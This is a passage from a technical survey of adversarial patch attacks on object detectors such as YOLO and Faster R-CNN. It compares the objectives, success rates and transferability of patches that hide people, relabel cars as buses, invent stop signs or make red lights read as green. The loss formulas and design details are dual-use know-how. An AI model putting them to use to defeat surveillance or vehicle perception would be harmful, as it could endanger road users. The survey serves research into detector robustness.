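The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over training images and random changes to the patch $P$, such as rotations and brightness shifts. The $s_i$ are raw scores, positive when the detector finds an object and negative when it doesn't. Wu and colleagues call them objectness scores, but for one-stage detectors such as YOLOv2 they measure the strength of the "person" class.

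The term inside the sum is a squared hinge. A candidate with a score of 2 adds 9, one with a score of 0 adds 1, and one at −1 or below adds nothing. The slope is $2(s_i+1)$ above −1 and zero below it. Since the gradient determines how the pattern changes, candidates scoring below −1 have no influence on it.

A plain sum of scores would work much worse than the hinge. Suppose four candidates have scores of 2, −3, −3 and −3, and only the first produces a detection. A change to the patch that lowers only the first score, to −1.5, hides the object, while one that lowers only the other three, to −6, achieves nothing. The plain sum is −10.5 after the useful change and −16 after the useless one, so minimising it would favour the useless one. The hinge gives 0 for the useful change and 9 for the other. Wu and colleagues describe this as not wasting the patch's "capacity" on scores already far below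 the threshold.

The cut-off at −1 includes a safety margin. In their physical tests, Wu and colleagues counted a YOLOv2 score above zero as a detection, so the optimisation also lowers scores between −1 and zero, which already count as misses. But if a logistic function converts the scores to probabilities, as is usual, −1 corresponds to about 0.27. A candidate at −1.5, or 0.18, no longer affects the pattern, yet a system with a threshold of 0.1 would still report it. The objective nevertheless produced Wu and colleagues' strongest patch against YOLOv2.

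### Stop signs, filmed from 30 feet

Eykholt and colleagues tested their objective on stop signs using two kinds of printed attack. One was a poster of a full-size stop sign, with the pattern anywhere on its surface, which they placed over a real sign. The other was a pair of rectangular stickers that they stuck near the top and bottom of a real sign. Their early patterns were heavily pixelated and worked less well from farther away, so they added a penalty for abrupt colour changes.

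They started filming 30 feet (about 9 metres) from the sign and stopped when it had left the picture completely. They optimised the patterns on YOLOv2 and later ran the videos through Faster R-CNN as well, to see whether the attack transferred. The table gives the frames in which each detector reported no stop sign:

| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
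| YOLOv2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

Against YOLOv2, the stickers worked almost as well as the poster indoors, although they covered much less of the sign. They failed mainly when the sign was partly outside the picture. The poster didn't have this weakness, probably because some of its pattern was always in view.

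The YOLOv2 results are stronger than they look because the researchers used a low threshold of 0.1, so even weak detections counted against the attack. The version of Faster R-CNN they used had a default threshold of 0.8. If they kept it, a sign detected with a confidence of 0.7 counted as missed, which makes the transfer results look better for the attacker. Even so, Faster R-CNN found the sign in most outdoor frames, so a system that took a majority vote over those frames would have recognised it.

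The main gap in the experiment is that Eykholt and colleagues give no figures for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way, so some of the misses may be due to distance, lighting or the sign being at the edge of the picture. Successive frames of a short video are also nearly identical, so 236 frames are much weaker evidence than 236 separate photographs.

### Hiding people

Thys and colleagues wanted to hide people with a square of printed cardboard, about 40 cm on each side, held in front of the body. They give four reasons why this is harder than hiding a stop sign:

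- People differ in clothes, skin colour, size and pose, whereas stop signs are all octagonal and usually red.
- People appear in many settings, whereas stop signs mostly stand beside a road.
- A person looks different from the front and from the back.
- There is no fixed spot on a person for the patch, whereas its exact position on a sign is easy to calculate.

Wu and colleagues add that a pattern can cover a whole stop sign, while a patch on a person leaves the face, hands and legs visible. The detector can still use these parts to detect the person.

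The variety in people's appearance also changes how the attacker makes the patch. Earlier researchers attacking stop signs could take one picture of the sign and vary its size and angle. No single picture can represent everyone, so Thys and colleagues used photographs of many different people. They ran YOLOv2 on the images, put the current patch in the centre of each detected person's box, and randomly varied the patch's size, brightness and contrast. They also added noise and rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees. Then they ran the detector again and adjusted the patch to lower the chosen score. Because the detector supplies the boxes, an attacker could use unlabelled footage from the place they want to enter.

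Their choice of data made the task somewhat easier. The Inria dataset mostly shows pedestrians at full length. They avoided the more varied COCO dataset, in which even a single hand can be labeled "person", because they couldn't have placed the patch consistently.

For the main test, they pasted the patches digitally onto Inria test images. They set the threshold at 0.4, a balance between precision and recall on the clean images, and measured recall, which here is the share of people that the detector still found:

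| Patch | Recall | AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| Lowers class score | 77.6% | 82.1% |
| Lowers product | 39.3% | 42.8% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.5% | 25.5% |

The AP values without a patch are 100% because Thys and colleagues used YOLOv2's own detections on the clean images as the correct answers. This suits a study of disappearance, since a patch can't hide a person the detector never found. It also means the AP values aren't comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, whose clean baseline for YOLOv2 was well below 100%.

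The noise patch hid about 13% of people just by covering part of them. Of the people the detector still found with the noise patch, the objectness pattern hid about 70%, the product pattern 55%, and the class pattern only 11%. These three figures assume that anyone detected with one of the other patches would also have been detected with the noise patch.

The results apply to only one threshold, whereas *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) plots recall against the threshold for its own attacks. Placement also matters, since the objectness patch was usually off-centre when it failed, and the optimisation had only placed it in the centre.

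The evidence for the printed patch is much weaker. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding it and wrote that it seemed to work quite well if they held it in the right position, but they didn't count successes. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), researchers ran the published code for the patch on their own training data and printed the result on a T-shirt, which hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 18% of cases. Their own design, which allows for the way cloth wrinkles, reached 57%. The T-shirt wasn't a fair test of the original cardboard patch, which stays flat, but it shows that the digital figures are a poor guide to how well a patch works on clothing.

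### Disagreement over the best objective

Hoory and colleagues tried the same three objectives on their parked car and found nearly the opposite ranking. They filmed the car from four metres away, moving the camera in a quarter circle around it. YOLOv2 reported no "car" in 80% of frames with the product patterns, 41% with the class patterns and 40% with the objectness patterns. From the car's left side, the product pattern worked in 90% of frames and the objectness pattern in none.

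Part of the difference comes from how Hoory and colleagues counted successes. When they pasted the patterns into images digitally, the objectness patterns lowered the scores across the whole picture and the detector found nothing. The class patterns left the objectness high, and YOLOv2 drew a correct box around the car but called it a person. They counted both outcomes as successes, which favours objectives that change the label. To their surprise, the product patterns barely lowered the objectness either. They concluded that the class score is easier to reduce than the objectness, which fits the teddy bear that Thys and colleagues saw.

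But counting can't explain the complete failure from the left side. Screens instead of cardboard, a car instead of people, and patterns optimised for particular viewing angles may all have contributed, and neither study separates these factors. Objectness still became the most common choice in later work on hiding people.

On newer detectors without an objectness score, the attack has to target the class score. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches* minimised YOLOv10's confidence in "person". YOLOv10 converts each class score to a probability separately, so "person" can fall without another class having to rise. Attacking the class score should therefore cause fewer accidental label changes than it did in YOLOv2, although the paper didn't test this.

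Other recent objectives target the position of the box as well as its score. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks* reports that lowering the overlap (IoU) alone doesn't work. In a trial on a single image, the IoU fell only to about 0.6 and the person remained detectable. The researchers therefore minimised the product of objectness, class score and IoU. With a patch made on YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN, the share of images in which at least one person had no overlapping box rose from 26% to 47%. The researchers had also changed the training images so that people took up less of the picture, so the new objective may not account for the whole increase.

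*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines penalties on confidence and on overlap with the true box with a third meant to disrupt non-maximum suppression. On the Inria images, its patches reduced AP to 0.9% on YOLOv2, 7.0% on YOLOv9 and 28.4% on Faster R-CNN, again counting the detector's clean output as 100%. Their rerun of the method of Thys and colleagues reduced AP to 5.7%, 15.8% and 39.4%, respectively. Thys and colleagues had reported 25.5% for their best patch on YOLOv2 with the same dataset. This large gap suggests that details such as patch size and image resolution can matter as much as the objective. The comparison has no plain control patch, so it doesn't show how much of each drop came from covering the person.

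## Label changes and invented objects

A label-change attack must make the detector report the wrong class for a real object, and a creation attack must make it report an object that isn't there. Both require raising some scores, whereas a disappearance attack only has to lower scores.

Changing a label is also riskier for the attacker with a detector than with a classifier, which always outputs a label. A detector that no longer recognises the object may output no detection for it, in which case the attack fails.

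### Keeping the box and changing its class

Suppose the best candidate box on a car has an objectness of 0.9 and a "car" score of 0.95, giving an overall score of 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86. If the detector discards boxes that score below 0.25, a patch can remove this one by lowering its objectness to 0.2, whatever the class scores are.

To make the detector label the car as a bus, the patch has to keep the objectness high, lower the "car" score and raise the "bus" score. If the objectness stays at 0.9 and the patch lowers "car" to 0.1 but raises "bus" only to 0.2, the box scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the detector discards it. If the patch raises "bus" to 0.8 but also lowers the objectness to 0.3, the box scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the detector discards it too. With an objectness of 0.9 and a "bus" score of 0.8, the box scores 0.72 and the detector reports a bus.

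The patch also has to change every other box that fits the car. Suppose a second box has an objectness of 0.8 and a "car" score of 0.9. Without a patch, non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes it as a duplicate of the stronger "car" box. If the patch changes the stronger box's label to "bus" but lowers the second box's "car" score only to 0.6, the second box still scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and becomes the strongest "car" box. NMS usually compares boxes only within a class, so it keeps both, and the detector reports a car and a bus in the same place. Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022) call this a double detection in *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*.

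A clean label change, without a double detection, has to meet two conditions:

$$\max_{i:\,\ell_i=\text{car}} s_i<\tau \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{i:\,\ell_i=\text{bus}} s_i\ge\tau$$

Here $s_i$ is the overall score of candidate box $i$ on the car, $\ell_i$ is its highest-scoring class and $\tau$ is the threshold. The first condition requires the car to disappear, and the second requires a bus to appear in its place. A given patch can therefore never cause more clean label changes than disappearances of the original label.

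### Cars relabelled as buses

Shapira and colleagues considered a road camera whose detector helps control traffic lights. Such a system may give buses priority, so a driver could gain if the detector mistook their car for a bus. The researchers wanted a single pattern that would work on the hood of any car.

They optimised the patch on recorded traffic video, pasting it onto many cars at once. The hood is near the middle of a distant car's bounding box, but its position in the box shifts as the car approaches, so they used a formula to move the patch with it.

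At each step, they first ran the detector on the unaltered frame and noted the final "car" boxes. They then added the patch and, before NMS, collected every candidate whose IoU with one of those boxes was at least 0.45. This finds the boxes on a car whatever class they now have. Let $R$ be this set, and let $C$ be the candidates in it that the detector still labels "car". If $a_i$ is a candidate's "car" score and $b_i$ its "bus" score, the two main parts of the objective are

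$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}-\log(1-a_i)\;+\;(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}-\log b_i$$

The first part is large when a "car" score is close to 1, and the second is large when a "bus" score is close to 0. Another term keeps the colours smooth. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.2, so raising the "bus" score counts four times as much as lowering the "car" score. If the "car" score fell too early, the candidate would drop below the threshold before the "bus" score had risen, and the optimisation would no longer include it. The objective has no separate term for objectness.

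When the patch was pasted onto 1,084 cars in frames held back from the same video, YOLOv5s labelled 94.6% of the cars as buses, compared with 4.2% for a patch of random colours. The same patch caused 89.8% and 93.5% of cars to be labelled as buses in videos from two other cameras. In the first of these videos, the random patch had the same effect on 13.3% of cars, so this mistake is sometimes easy to cause.

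The rate of double detections in the main test was 12.2%. Since 94.6% and 12.2% add up to more than 100%, some cars must count in both figures. The detector therefore reported between 82.4% and 87.8% of the cars only as buses. This range is the better measure for an attacker who needs to remove the "car" label.

Choosing boxes by IoU was essential. When the researchers optimised only on candidates that the detector still labelled "car", as Thys and colleagues had done with people in order to hide them, the success rate fell to 55.3% and double detections rose to 42.6%. That method drops a candidate from the optimisation as soon as the detector stops labelling it "car", even if the detector now labels it "truck", or labels it "bus" by only a narrow margin.

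The patch transferred poorly to other models. In this table, the first figure in each cell is the share of cars relabelled as buses and the second is the rate of double detections:

| Tested on | Random colours | Patch made on YOLOv5s | Patch made on all three YOLO models |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 3.1% / 40.6% | 9.7% / 31.2% | 77.8% / 25.4% |
| YOLOv4 | 3.2% / 0% | 10.4% / 43.0% | 87.6% / 30.7% |
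| YOLOv5s | 4.2% / 7.1% | 94.6% / 12.2% | 86.3% / 25.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.5% / 14.5% | 47.8% / 46.7% | 56.9% / 45.3% |

Optimising on an ensemble of all three YOLO models raised the success rate on YOLOv3 from 9.7% to 77.8%. YOLOv3 was one of the models the researchers optimised against, so this gain isn't evidence of transfer. Faster R-CNN was the only unseen model, and the ensemble raised the rate on it by just 9 percentage points. Shapira and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the target is one of a few common models, and the ensemble is useful in that case.

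In a physical test, two remote-controlled toy cars drove towards a camera with the patch, printed on paper, on their hoods. The patch succeeded 95.9% of the time, with 7.5% double detections, while a printed random pattern succeeded 3.7% of the time. On a toy car's door, the patch succeeded 94.2% of the time, but double detections rose to 33.3%.

The test shows that the pattern can survive printing and filming. It is much weaker evidence of how well the pattern would work on a full-size car seen by a street camera, where distance, weather and reflections from the hood all matter. The researchers also published a short video of the attack on a real car but gave no success rate for it.

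### Stop signs relabelled as people and balls

In their ShapeShifter attack, Chen and colleagues could alter the whole red area of the stop sign, far more than a patch on part of an object covers. They chose "person" and "sports ball" as target classes because these are fairly similar to a stop sign in size and shape. Other classes were less suitable. For instance, the detector couldn't recognise a truck that was too small in the picture.

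They first photographed the signs indoors from 15 combinations of distance and angle. The "person" sign produced its target label in 13 photographs, but the "sports ball" sign did so in only 6. In 8 others, mostly at close range, the detector labeled it a cake. Despite this difference, each sign stopped "stop sign" from being the top label in 14 of the 15 photographs.

In the drive-by test, the "sports ball" sign produced its target label in 36% of frames, and the "person" sign did so in 47%. In nearly all the other frames, the detector reported nothing at the sign.

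A third sign had no target class. Indoors, the detector labelled it a clock in 9 of 15 photographs, usually with 99% confidence. In footage of the same print from the moving car, the detector called it a bird in 6 of 367 frames and reported nothing in the other 361.

Chen and colleagues' success rule was also fairly generous. They counted an attack as successful if the target class had the highest confidence, even if the detector also produced a weaker "stop sign" box.

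### Traffic lights: one changed label or two errors?

Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, tried to make detectors report a red traffic light as green. They put a square patch directly under the light, since an attacker can't easily cover the light itself. Their objective rewarded the label "green" and, optionally, the correct box position. They also penalised green areas in the patch, to keep the detector from reporting a nonexistent green light there.

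With the box-position term, the attack worked on digital images of a mobile traffic light, but the printed patch suppressed the red light without producing a green one. A printed patch made without this term did produce a green detection. A heat map of the image areas that influenced the detector showed a strong response to "green" at the top of that patch. This suggests that the detector missed the real red light and detected a false green one on the patch.

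For a car, the difference may not matter if the false light is close enough to the real one. In later tests with a self-driving research car, the researchers left out the box-position term because it hadn't helped, and the car's software tolerated small errors in the light's position. Under an overcast sky, the car's output showed some red lights as green, though not consistently. The evidence from the mobile light is weaker still, because the researchers judged those results by eye.

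### Inventing stop signs

An attacker who wants to invent an object needs only one box above the threshold, and can choose which surface to put the pattern on. Eykholt and colleagues tried this on YOLOv2 with stickers that look nothing like a stop sign to a person. Their method first raised a candidate box's objectness to 0.2, then raised its "stop sign" probability. At their threshold of 0.1, a probability above 0.5 was enough, because 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

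The researchers put several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The success rate varied with the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement more than it had in their disappearance attack. They called the results preliminary and had spent much less time on this attack, so the comparison is weak evidence about which goal is harder. The low detection threshold, which had made the disappearance test stricter, made this one easier, and having several stickers in view gave the attack several chances per frame.

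Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, compared the two goals more evenly, using stop signs and YOLOv3. To hide a real sign, they covered 20% to 25% of it with stickers. To invent one, they printed a poster 60 cm on each side, optimised to raise both the objectness and the probability of "stop sign" at its position in the image. They nested the poster's design so that the whole pattern works from far away and the centre works at close range.

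Hiding a sign worked better from far away and at wide angles, while inventing one worked better close up and from the front. Averaged over four angles, the stickers hid the sign in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. On a cloudy day, the poster succeeded in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, at every angle tested. Distance weakens a real sign's features, which makes it easier to hide, but it also blurs the pattern an invented sign depends on.

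They then drove past the signs at 6 and 30 km/h while recording on a phone from inside the car. Hiding objects succeeded in 60% to 75% of frames and inventing them in 63% to 81%, so neither was clearly more successful.

Transfer to other detectors also depended on the goal. Outdoors, patterns made on YOLOv3 hid the sign from Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, in only 9% of frames, but made it report a false sign in 56.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is especially sensitive to stop signs, which would make hiding them harder and inventing them easier. Lowering the score threshold involves the same trade-off. If a designer reduces it from 0.5 to 0.2, the detector will report a real sign that scores 0.3, but also an invented sign with that score.

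### Invented signs from a text-to-image model

A newer method uses an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion, which produces pictures from written descriptions. They described a sign but replaced some of its familiar features, for example putting a painted ghost in place of the word "STOP". They then adjusted the generator's inputs until YOLOv5 identified the picture as a stop sign. A second term in the objective kept the picture close to the altered part of the description, so that the generator wouldn't restore the missing word.

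The detector may be making a strange mistake with these pictures or just recognising an imperfect copy of a sign. The researchers asked 121 people whether an image showed a real sign. Only 21% said yes for the generated pictures, compared with 90% for real signs.

They also varied the description. With the text removed, 19% of people in a separate group still recognised a stop sign, while the detector reported one in 82% of images. With the usual shape, colour, text and pattern all removed, 16% of people recognised a stop sign and the detector reported one in 54% of images. Resemblance to real signs therefore explains part of the success but probably not all of it. The optimisation also mattered, since success fell to 0.9% without the term that rewards detection.

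Outdoors, 60 cm square posters succeeded in 83.3% of frames. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night, whereas a false 5 km/h speed limit stayed above 96% in all lighting. In a test from straight ahead on a sunny day, six detectors that the researchers hadn't used to make the stop sign also reported it in 64% to 100% of frames, and two production cars displayed invented signs in 97% of runs.

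Ma and colleagues pasted their generated sign and Zhao and colleagues' older poster into photographs to compare them. The poster fooled YOLOv3, the model it was made on, in 98.6% of cases, but it fooled seven other detectors in only 0.5% to 20.4%. The generated sign fooled the same eight models in 42% to 100% of cases.

The older poster did much worse in Ma and colleagues' tests than its makers had reported. On Mask R-CNN, for example, its success rate was 6.7%, compared with 56.2% in Zhao and colleagues' outdoor videos. The small size of the pasted copies may explain much of the gap, since this type of pattern works best close up. Ma and colleagues made them no more than 150 pixels wide and shrank many of them further.

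### Is a label change harder than a disappearance?

For a given patch, a clean label change can't be the easier result, and Chen and colleagues' drive-by tests show that it can be much harder.

The comparison can change when the attacker makes a separate patch for each goal and the two classes are similar. In Hoory and colleagues' tests, patterns meant to hide a parked car sometimes made the detector call it a bus or a truck instead. Making a detector mislabel a car as a similar vehicle may therefore be easier than making it miss the car. Shapira and colleagues' high success rates fit this explanation. Their target label was "bus" in one test and "truck" in a second, where the success rate was 88.9%, but they didn't try a class that looks very different from a car. They also didn't make a patch to hide the same cars, so we can't tell from their results which goal is harder.

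### What each goal is worth to an attacker

A person who wants to avoid a surveillance camera gains most if the detector misses them. Someone attacking a stop sign gains no more from a wrong label than from a missing one, so the extra work of choosing a new label would be wasted.

A label change is more useful to an attacker when the new label leads to a different action. In the system that Shapira and colleagues imagined, a driver gains priority only if the camera reports a bus, so hiding the car would gain nothing. Similarly, a misread speed limit can change how fast a car drives. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader on the road. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) consider a chosen wrong label more destructive than an arbitrary one, but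 their tests on a production car used only hiding and arbitrary wrong labels.

Traffic lights are the clearest example of why an attacker would change an object's label rather than hide or invent an object. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that a car with a stored map knows where to expect a light, so it can notice a missing one and reject one in an implausible place. A real light mislabeled as green passes both checks because it is where the map shows a light.

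A creation attack doesn't require access to a real sign. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put the pattern on a billboard, the back of a vehicle or a T-shirt. A false stop sign or a very low speed limit could make a car brake suddenly in fast traffic. The attack works only if the detector reports the sign early enough for the car to react. In a driving simulator, Ma and colleagues' sign stopped the car in all 10 runs. Zhao and colleagues' pattern never stopped it, because the detector recognised the pattern only at short range.

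## What it means for a patch to be universal

Researchers call a patch universal when they intend one fixed pattern to work on many inputs, but they don't all mean the same inputs. A patch that works on many objects may still fail on a different detector. Shapira and colleagues made a patch that caused a detector to label cars as buses, and it worked on more than nine in ten cars in new video frames. When they tested it on YOLOv3, which they hadn't used to make the patch, it worked on fewer than one in ten.

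Five things can change while the pattern stays the same:

- the image, if the pattern works on photographs its makers didn't use
- the object, if it works on any person or any car and not just on one
- the position, if it works wherever it lands in the picture
- the class, if a pattern made to hide people also hides dogs or buses
- the model, if it works on detectors it wasn't made for, which researchers usually call transfer

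Wu and colleagues use "universal" only to mean that a patch works across images and objects. They list transfer between detectors, transfer between datasets and robustness to viewing conditions as separate goals. Other papers use the term more loosely, so a reader has to check what a given experiment varied.

### From faint noise to clothing

The term comes from work on classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint noise pattern $v$ that would change a classifier's answer on most photographs. They required

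$$\|v\|_p\le\xi \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq\hat k(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\hat k(x)$ is the classifier's label for image $x$, $\mu$ is the distribution of natural images, $\xi$ limits the size of the noise, and $\delta$ is the share of images on which the noise may fail. With $\delta = 0.2$, for example, the noise can count as universal even if it fails on a fifth of all images.

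Their algorithm goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current noise already fools the classifier on an image, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that would push that image into another class, adds this to $v$ and shrinks the result back to the permitted size. It repeats the pass until the noise fools enough of the images.

With 10,000 training images and a limit of 10 brightness levels per pixel, the noise changed the labels of 78% to 94% of unseen images, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, 500 training images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, were enough to fool the network on more than 30% of new images.

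Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried each pattern on the other networks and called the patterns "doubly universal", though the label fits some better than others. The pattern made on VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on at least 53% of images, while the one made on GoogLeNet fooled the other networks on 39% to 46%.

An attacker cannot print faint noise over a whole scene. In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to physical objects and replaced "image-agnostic" with "instance-agnostic", meaning that one pattern should work on every member of a category, such as every person. Many earlier physical attacks had targeted one particular object. They optimised their pattern using Faster R-CNN and 200 photographs of people with different builds and poses, and warped it at random to imitate stretched cloth.

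In computer-generated scenes, one version of Faster R-CNN recognised 98% of standing figures in their original clothes and 96% of those camouflaged with ordinary pictures. It recognised only 7% when the optimised pattern was on eight regions of their clothing and accessories, and 39% when it was on three. Huang and colleagues then put the pattern on volunteers of different builds, who walked towards a camera in five places, and the detector recognised them in 15% to 34% of frames. This is good evidence that a pattern can work on different people, but weaker evidence that a single patch can, because the full effect needed eight patterned regions.

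### Choosing the patch before seeing the scene

Let $A(x,P,t)$ be image $x$ with patch $P$ pasted in under transformation $t$, which sets its position, size, angle and brightness. Let $f$ be the detector and $J$ the number that the attacker wants to make small. An attacker who fits a pattern to one image, with a fixed placement $t_0$, solves

$$P_x=\arg\min_P\; J\big(f(A(x,P,t_0))\big)$$

The maker of a universal patch solves

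$$P^{*}=\arg\min_P\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;t\sim\mathcal T}\Big[J\big(f(A(x,P,t))\big)\Big]$$

The attacker chooses a single patch to optimize the average over a collection of images $\mathcal D$ and a range of transformations $\mathcal T$, before knowing which image or placement will come up. Wu and colleagues used an objective of this form to hide people from detectors. To make a patch for several detectors, they summed the objective over them.

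The patch is optimised only for the images, transformations and detectors in the formula's average, so a claim of universality covers only those. Whether the patch works on anything else needs a separate test.

A universal patch can't beat patches fitted to each image separately, at least on the quantity being minimised:

$$\min_P\,\mathbb{E}\big[J\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\min_P J\big]$$

This holds because an attacker who may choose a new pattern every time could always choose the universal one. Suppose there are only three possible patterns and two photographs, and each pattern leaves the person in the photograph with the following score:

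| Pattern | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An attacker who fits a separate pattern to each photograph uses A for the first and B for the second, which leaves an average detection score of 0.05. The best single pattern for the pair is C, which leaves an average of 0.20, although it is not the best for either photograph. If the detector's threshold is 0.25, C still hides both people and so works as well as A and B, but if the threshold is 0.1, C hides neither person.

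### One pixel to the side

A patch can work on thousands of new images and still fail if it moves slightly. Pavlitskaya and colleagues used 10,000 COCO images and the detector YOLOv3 to make patches meant to suppress every detection in an image, then tested them on 5,000 other images. A patch kept in the centre of the image had a 95% success rate, measured against a white control patch. Moving it by even a single pixel reduced the rate to about 18%.

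This is probably because YOLOv3 shrinks the image in steps, and shifting the patch by one pixel changes how its pattern lines up with those steps. A patch that never moves during optimisation can come to depend on one exact alignment. Pavlitskaya and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Placing the patch at random positions during optimisation raised the success rate to 72.1%. Also varying the position between images in the same batch, the small group that the optimisation processes together, raised it to 73.5%. The researchers conclude that this variation helps, but runs that differed only in their random starting values varied by up to 3.75 percentage points, so the 1.4-point gap is weak evidence.

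For use with printed patches, they added random changes of colour, brightness, contrast, angle and size (expectation over transformation, or EOT). The average success rate was then 56.1%. The fall from 95% to 72% and then to 56% gives a rough idea of how much success an attacker loses each time the patch has to work in a wider range of conditions. Part of the last drop may be due to patch size, since the patch was now sometimes only 60 pixels wide instead of 100. In a small preliminary test, patches narrower than 60 pixels had never exceeded a 50% success rate.

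### Hiding classes that nobody targeted

Wu and colleagues made separate patches to hide people, horses and buses, and tested each on all 20 classes of the Pascal VOC dataset. The "person" patch lowered average precision (AP) more than a plain grey patch did in every class. AP for television sets fell from 75.4 to 12.4, compared with 61.8 for the grey patch, and AP for cows fell from 83.3 to 2.4, compared with 28.6.

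A patch's intended class is evidently a poor guide to which classes it will hide. The "horse" patch did no better than a grey one on 10 of the 20 classes, including horses (an AP of 27.9, against 22.7 with grey). It did better than grey on people, a class it wasn't made for (16.0, against 35.8 with grey).

Wu and colleagues suggest that the "person" patch works so widely because people appear alongside most other objects in photographs. But COCO, the dataset they used for their patches, also has far more pictures of people than of horses or buses, so the "person" patch may work better because it was trained on more varied images. Their experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

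### Transfer between detectors

Transfer to other detectors is the least predictable kind of universality. In digital tests, Wu and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch cut that detector's AP for people from 63.6 to 10.7. It also cut the AP of one version of Faster R-CNN from 82.2 to 21.5, whereas a grey patch cut it only to 50.0. The patch they had made on that version of Faster R-CNN was slightly less effective against it, cutting its AP to 23.5. That patch also transferred less well to YOLOv3, leaving an AP of 40.2, compared with 18.1 for the YOLOv2 patch.

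Full knowledge of a detector therefore doesn't guarantee the strongest patch against it. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, a much larger study in which they made 280 patches and tested them on 28 detectors, nearly all from the YOLO family. Patches made on almost every other group of models worked better against YOLO-NAS than patches made on YOLO-NAS itself. Within a group, patches made on larger models usually transferred better than those made on smaller ones. Patches made on YOLO-NAS, on the transformer-based RT-DETR and on the two smallest YOLOv8 models transferred worst.

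Hoory and colleagues had much less success with the patterns they displayed on a parked car. Patterns made on YOLOv2 worked on YOLOv3 in only 10.5% to 13.8% of frames and didn't transfer at all to Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN. Hoory and colleagues optimised their patterns for one car from particular angles, whereas Wu and colleagues used 10,000 varied photographs. Averaging over many scenes may also help a patch transfer between models, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show this.

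Patches made for classifiers barely transfer to detectors. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested such patches on five detectors, and mAP fell by only 3 to 4.4 points. Some of that drop could come from the patches covering parts of the picture. Adding natural image noise increased the drop to 16 to 21 points, but the comparison has no result for the noise alone.

Work on driving and pedestrian detectors in 2026 has improved transfer without making it reliable. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised one patch on two detectors at once and adjusted the weight of each during the process. They compared different sets of detectors, including SSD, an older one-stage model. The table gives the mAP on COCO images, where lower means a stronger attack:

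| Detectors used to make the patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 (unseen) |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1 | 33.9 (unseen) | 21.0 |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2 (unseen) | 28.3 | 29.0 |
| All three | 22.9 | 29.4 | 30.7 |

Zhu and colleagues chose the patch in the table's top row as their main method. It reduced the mAP of SSD, which it had never been optimised against, to 32.1, compared with 56.9 for a grey patch and 52.1 for a white one. The attack therefore transferred, although to only one unseen model. Adding a detector to the optimisation set can also weaken the attack on another. The patch optimised on YOLOv5 and SSD reduced SSD's mAP to 21.0, but the one optimised on Faster R-CNN as well reduced it only to 30.7. Some of the differences may be chance, since the patch that had never been optimised on YOLOv5 did better against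 it than one that had.

The other 2026 results differ on how well patches transfer between detectors. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed patterned clothing to hide people from raised cameras. Their pattern made using YOLOv5 had an 87% success rate against YOLOv2, but patterns made using YOLO models had only 4% to 30% success against Faster R-CNN. Patterns made using Deformable DETR, a descendant of DETR, succeeded about 74% of the time against YOLO models, while patterns made using YOLO models succeeded 16% to 62% of the time against Deformable DETR. However, in a separate comparison in the same paper, the pattern made using YOLOv2 reached 79% against Faster R-CNN, so the 4% to 30% range can't be a fixed limit.

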